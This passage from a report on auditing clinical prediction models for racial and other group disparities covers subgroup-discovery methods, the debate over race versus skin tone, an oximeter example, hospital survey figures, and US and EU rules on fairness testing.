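Some of the other groups are more informative. In a group that included many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts (95% interval about 0% to 20%), compared with 47% overall. In a group with many tubes or other devices visible in the images and many patients who needed an interpreter, it detected 37%. A third group included many images with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, the average of its sensitivity and specificity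 on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers, so this gain is uncertain.

The software's groups didn't reveal a difference that a racial audit found. The model's sensitivity was 60% for Black patients, 13 points above the average, and its specificity was 89%, 5 points below, so Black patients got more positive results, both right and wrong. Bissoto and colleagues call this the largest disparity among the groups defined by recorded data. But Black patients weren't strongly concentrated in any of the software's 15 groups, and the only racial category the researchers linked to a group was Pacific Islander.

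### Chance groups and meaningless ones

An audit that searches for badly served groups will find some by chance. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 50% for everyone, and an auditor divides the sick patients at random into 15 groups of 100. The model's sensitivity in the worst group will typically be about 41%, but it would be about 50% in new patients assigned to that group in the same way. Bissoto and colleagues reduced this risk by finding groups in one set of images, measuring performance in another and correcting for the number of tests.

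A group can also be real without meaning anything to doctors or patients. One of the 15 groups could not be explained by any recorded trait, and two groups with similar descriptions differed by 6 points in accuracy. The groups also depended on the network that described the images. With a network trained on biomedical images, the researchers found groups related to lung disease and older age, but no longer found the one related to body mass index. They also tested the method by adding artificial marks to the X-rays, and the software correctly separated every combination. Because the marks were deliberately given a strong link to disease, this test shows that the method can find strong patterns, but it doesn't show that the unexplained groups are real.

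Neher and Wolfson propose a method whose groups are easier to describe. For each recorded trait, their software sorts patients from lowest to highest value, then compares their running share of actual outcomes with their running share of predicted ones. If patients under 60 account for 30% of deaths but 40% of predicted deaths, the difference is 10 percentage points. The software then shuffles the patients' results 500 times to see how often chance produces a difference that large. It splits the patients on the trait with the clearest result and repeats the search within each part, until no difference is significant after correction for multiple tests or it has made five successive splits.

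Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models that predict death after a heart attack. The traits most consistently associated with differences in performance were age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. They warn that results for the smallest groups may not hold up in new data, and they recommend checking whether the pattern remains without those groups. The method can only find groups that the recorded traits describe, so it would miss oximeter errors that vary with skin tone if the records don't include skin tone.

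### The argument over replacing race

Some argue that audits should group patients by the attribute that causes the error. Papers by Martin and colleagues and by Marlar and colleagues criticise using race as a proxy for skin colour. An auditor who identifies the cause can suggest a precise remedy that can also help in countries with different racial categories. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes have proposed using software to create "race-like" groups from patterns of segregation, so that developers can address racial inequality without relying on official categories.

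*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) argues that audits shouldn't replace race with other groupings, such as those based on housing segregation. Race is a social invention, but people and institutions act on it, so an audit that leaves it out can't measure the results of those actions. Groups based on housing segregation may also make little sense in schools or courts, where race works differently. And people would probably interpret the new groups as races, just as customers of ancestry-testing companies interpret genetic ancestry as race despite geneticists' warnings.

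Accountability is another reason to keep race as a category. US civil rights law prohibits racial discrimination, and patients, journalists and regulators know what a claim about Black patients means. If a hospital reports only that its model performs badly for "group 6", patients can't tell whether they belong to that group, and no one can organise on its behalf.

Hanna and colleagues also criticise most fairness research for treating race as a fixed trait with a handful of values. They adapt the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of different things people call race, such as the category a person ticks on a form, the race other people see, and physical appearance. Each suits different questions, which supports a middle position in which auditors choose the grouping to fit the question. The table applies this idea to clinical audits.

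| Question | Suitable grouping |
|---|---|
| Does a sensor or camera work on dark skin? | Measured skin tone |
| Do staff treat patients differently because of how they look? | Race as others perceive it, or appearance |
| Does the tool miss more illness in a group that already has worse health? | Self-reported race |
| Does a genetic variant cause the error? | The variant, or ancestry if the variant is unknown |
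| Do cost or language barriers leave gaps in the records? | Insurance, income or language |

The middle position is the most convincing, but it assumes that the auditor knows what to ask. A racial gap is often the first sign of a problem, as when the Michigan result renewed attention to oximeters. Self-reported race is therefore a good starting point, and other groupings can then help find the cause. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure of race where possible. They also cite research suggesting that people may describe their race differently after gaining income, losing a job or going to prison, so even self-reported race can partly reflect the inequality an audit is meant to measure.

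Some of the disagreement rests on a contrast between medically meaningful groups, such as skin tone, and socially imposed ones, such as race, but socially imposed categories can also have medical effects. Under the old kidney equation, some patients waited longer for a transplant only because they were recorded as Black. Skin tone matters to an oximeter partly because pigment absorbs light and partly because of how people developed the device. Were and colleagues attribute oximeters' worse performance for Black patients largely to development on data from mostly White patients. Skin tone can also affect how staff treat someone, so a gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients needn't come from a sensor.

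### An oximeter inside a risk score

Suppose a hospital uses a risk score that alerts a doctor when a patient's oxygen is low. Of 3,000 patients whose oxygen is truly low, 1,000 are Black, 1,000 Asian and 1,000 White. Among them, 700 of the Black patients, 300 of the Asian patients and none of the White patients have dark skin. When staff take a reading, the oximeter detects low oxygen in 60% of dark-skinned patients and 80% of the others. Staff take the reading in time for 90% of Asian and White patients but only 75% of Black patients, whatever their skin tone. The table shows the share of patients for whom the score alerts a doctor, now and after the hospital fixes either problem.

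| | Now | Oximeter fixed | Delays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.5% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Asian | 66.6% | 72.0% | 66.6% |
| White | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Dark skin | 47.7% | 63.6% | 54.0% |
| Lighter skin | 70.2% | 70.2% | 72.0% |

An audit by race finds a gap of 22.5 points between Black and White patients, but it can't show how much of it comes from the oximeter. Adjusting Black patients' readings would not help the 300 dark-skinned Asian patients and would cause unnecessary alarms for lighter-skinned Black patients.

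An audit by skin tone alone can also mislead. After the hospital fixes the oximeter, the device works equally well for dark-skinned and lighter-skinned patients, but a gap of 6.6 points remains between the two groups. It remains because most of the dark-skinned patients are Black, and Black patients still wait longer for a reading. An auditor without data on race might wrongly blame the oximeter. To separate the two problems, the hospital should compare readings with blood tests by skin tone, and compare waiting times by race.

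The hospital also needs a measure of oxygen that doesn't come from the oximeter. If it uses the oximeter's readings as the label, patients whom the device misreads will count as healthy and the audit will miss the error. Blood tests avoid this problem, but staff order them mostly for patients they are already worried about, so the patients whom the oximeter falsely cleared are the least likely to have one.

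## Surveys and rules on who audits clinical AI

Most US hospitals that use predictive models report checking at least some of them for bias, although no federal rule specifies how. They reported this in the American Hospital Association's information technology survey, which covers any risk score or prediction built into the medical record, including forecasts of missed appointments. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for hospitals that use such models.

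| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive models | 1,696 | 1,587 |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Checked some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Checked any model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |

The share of hospitals checking any model for bias barely changed, but more hospitals checked most of their models. About 71% of all hospitals used predictive models in 2024, so roughly 40% of all hospitals both used them and checked all or most of them for bias. Of the hospitals that used models, 21% answered "don't know", which leaves about 5% that said they had checked none. The chief information officer usually answered the survey, and a hospital whose chief information officer doesn't know whether anyone has tested its models is unlikely to be acting on the results.

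News coverage has often given a lower figure for bias checks. The University of Minnesota describes a *Health Affairs* study of 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey, which found that 61% checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 44% matches the share in the table that checked all or most of their models, so it probably leaves out the 29% that checked only some. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger health system. The cost of staff time is a plausible reason, since Stanford's audit took 115 person-hours per setting.

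Even the lower figure probably overstates how many hospitals audit by race. The surveys count hospitals that say they evaluated "bias", but the published results don't show which groups the hospitals compared, what they measured or how many patients they included. A hospital that only compared average scores for men and women could be counted alongside one that compared sensitivity across five racial groups. Only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024, and those with an audit programme may have been more likely to reply. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and similar traits, but this can't correct for that bias.

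### Who was in the data, and how well the tool worked for them

Public documents on medical devices rarely report the race of the people studied or the device's performance by race. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6%, about 25 devices, gave the race or ethnicity of the people in their studies. Even a summary that does so may omit performance by group. For example, it can state that 12% of the patients were Black without giving the device's sensitivity for them.

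*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) found that the FDA summaries for 17 of 130 AI devices mentioned considering performance in different demographic groups. Those groups could be defined by sex or age, so at most 13% of the summaries had results by race. Companies may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing a product sees only the summary and whatever the vendor sends.

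Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed the studies behind 690 clinical decision instruments in *Potential for algorithmic bias in clinical decision instrument development*. Such instruments are scores and checklists that doctors use to decide, for example, whether a head injury needs a scan. Most don't involve AI. In the development studies, 73% of participants were White.

A mostly White sample is a good reason to ask how well the instruments work for other patients, but it doesn't show how well they work. The percentage of White participants matters less than the number of those other patients who had the outcome. A study of 10,000 people can measure sensitivity for Black patients far more precisely than a study of 1,000 with the same share of White participants.

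A racially balanced sample doesn't guarantee equal performance. The care-management algorithm would have underestimated Black patients' needs however many Black patients its developers had included, because it predicted cost. In the X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, networks trained on racially balanced images still had unequal false positive rates. Conversely, an instrument developed mostly on White patients can work equally well for everyone if its inputs carry the same risk in every group. Counting participants takes little effort and shows where an audit is missing, but it can't replace an audit.

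### The US non-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability (LeadingAge, *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*). The 2024 regulation that implements it (full text on govinfo) has a section on "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI.

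That section bars hospitals, clinics and insurers from discriminating through the use of these tools. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify the tools they use that have race, or any of the other listed traits, as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk began in May 2025. Developers have no duties under the section unless they also provide care or insurance with federal money.

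In October 2025 a federal court struck down provisions on gender identity in the regulation. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists these provisions and confirms that the government will not enforce them. The section on decision support tools isn't on the list, so it still applies in December 2026.

The rule doesn't require hospitals to measure performance gaps. The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, which are a poor guide to where racial gaps occur. A hospital could leave a chest X-ray model out of the search entirely because the model takes only an image. A thorough search would find most risk scores because they use age, but that gives the hospital no particular reason to check their results by race. The general ban still applies to all these tools, but a hospital can't tell whether it is complying unless it compares results between racial groups.

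The duty to search could also encourage hospitals to remove race from a formula and do nothing more. The regulation doesn't forbid race as an input, but removing it is the simplest way to show an effort. As the colorectal cancer score showed, a formula without race can still have a large racial gap.

When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the regulation, it explained how it might judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable. It could consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. This flexibility suits a rule that covers both university hospitals and rural clinics, but it leaves hospitals unsure how much testing is enough.

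Enforcement is also uncertain. A performance gap is usually evidence of unequal effects rather than intent to discriminate. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects.

### The transparency rule and its narrowing

A second federal rule, HTI-1, applies to developers of medical record software. Federal certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that supplies a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, a set often called a model card.

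HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what the card must contain, including the "validity and fairness" of the predictions in the developer's test data and whether the tool uses data on race, ethnicity or language. Developers have to give fairness results from outside data, or from the hospital's own patients, only "when available". The rule lets developers choose the fairness measure and the groups, so a comparison of AUC between men and women could satisfy it.

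The government is now removing these requirements. In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5. The rule eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional watchdog. As of early December, developers must therefore still give users a model card, but only for a few more weeks.

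HHS's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to ASTP/ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but the final rule removes 14. Both versions remove the model cards.

Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), gives ONC's specific reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

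The commenters have the better argument. A committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert can use a table of sensitivities by race, even if a nurse on a night shift can't. Four fifths of the hospitals using predictive models in 2024 got at least some from their record vendor, and few of them could work out for themselves how that vendor had trained or tested a model. ONC's appeal to the non-discrimination rule is also weak, because hospitals are expected under that rule to use the information developers give them, and HTI-5 ends the developers' duty to provide it. The cards did have serious limits. Developers wrote them about their own products, and nobody has shown that hospitals with access to them ran better audits. The 2024 survey can't show whether they did, because the requirement hadn't yet begun.

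HTI-5 also ends a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic concludes that no federal rule will then require developers to keep monitoring these tools after hospitals start using them, and that many of the tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

### Device guidance in the United States

For software that does count as a medical device, the FDA recommends testing by group but doesn't generally require it. In guidance from 2017, the agency asks manufacturers to analyse clinical study results by age, race and ethnicity, and to report how many people from each group took part. In draft guidance on AI devices published in January 2025, it recommends reporting performance, with confidence intervals, for groups defined by traits such as sex, age, race and ethnicity.

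Like the pulse oximeter draft, these documents describe the FDA's current thinking and don't bind companies. FDA reviewers can still ask for more evidence about a particular device, which gives the recommendations some force. But a company can argue that its study was too small to analyse by race, and the guidance sets no limit on how large a performance gap may be.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. Their instructions must also describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people. The Act doesn't specify the groups, the measure or a maximum gap.

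European data protection law generally forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. A developer may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must also restrict access to the data, not pass them to anyone else, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

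The article permits the use of racial data but doesn't require any hospital to collect them.

The duties for AI in medical devices were originally due to begin in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, they don't apply as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must act | Groups named | Does it require measuring a gap? |
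|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 | Hospitals, clinics and insurers with federal funding | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | No, only reasonable efforts |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record software | None for the fairness results | In effect yes, by a measure the developer chooses |
| FDA guidance | Device manufacturers | Age, sex, race, ethnicity | No, it recommends results by group |
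| EU AI Act, not yet in force for devices | Developers of high-risk systems | None listed | It requires a search for bias, and results by group where appropriate |

Of the three US entries, the only one that obliges anyone to produce a fairness result is therefore the one about to end.

### Voluntary standards

The 29 STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024, came out of a consultation with more than 350 people from 58 countries. Some are for people who create health datasets, and the rest are for people who use them. Creators should document who is in a dataset, who is missing, and how they assigned people to categories such as race. Users should identify in advance which groups a tool might harm in its particular setting, then report its performance for those groups. The recommendations are voluntary, but they are more demanding than any of the laws above, and they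 avoid a fixed list of races that would make little sense outside the United States.

Other standards cover the reporting of research. Under TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should report performance in key groups with confidence intervals. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that such standards specify what to disclose but not what result is good enough for a hospital to proceed. Their software compares performance between groups against preset limits and returns "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". On 99,492 records of hospital patients with diabetes, a model failed with an AUC gap of 0.262 between groups.

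The third verdict is an improvement because it stops a hospital from treating a small sample as evidence that there is no gap. A general limit on AUC gaps is harder to defend, because an accurate model can exceed it and a model can meet it while still missing far more patients in one group at the threshold the hospital uses.

### Proposals for health systems

Some writers want hospitals to replace the federal requirements with their own. In the November 2026 opinion piece, Runquist calls on hospital leaders to govern tools before deploying them, require transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. Runquist adapts existing frameworks and assigns each decision to a particular part of the leadership. This addresses the real problem of split accountability. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating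 predictive models, and a quarter named four. Runquist also offers criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as an input, and acknowledges that the evidence concentrates on bias against Black patients.

Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 model-card items into purchase contracts and asking for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large health system could probably insist on this, but a small hospital that depends on one vendor for its records has less bargaining power. Vendors would then give the least information to the hospitals least able to run their own audits.

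The post also recommends recording each time staff override a tool. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. A hospital that kept such a record could compare override rates by race without waiting for patients' outcomes. Overrides depend on the reviewers' judgement, though, so equal rates could mean that the tool and the reviewers make the same mistakes.
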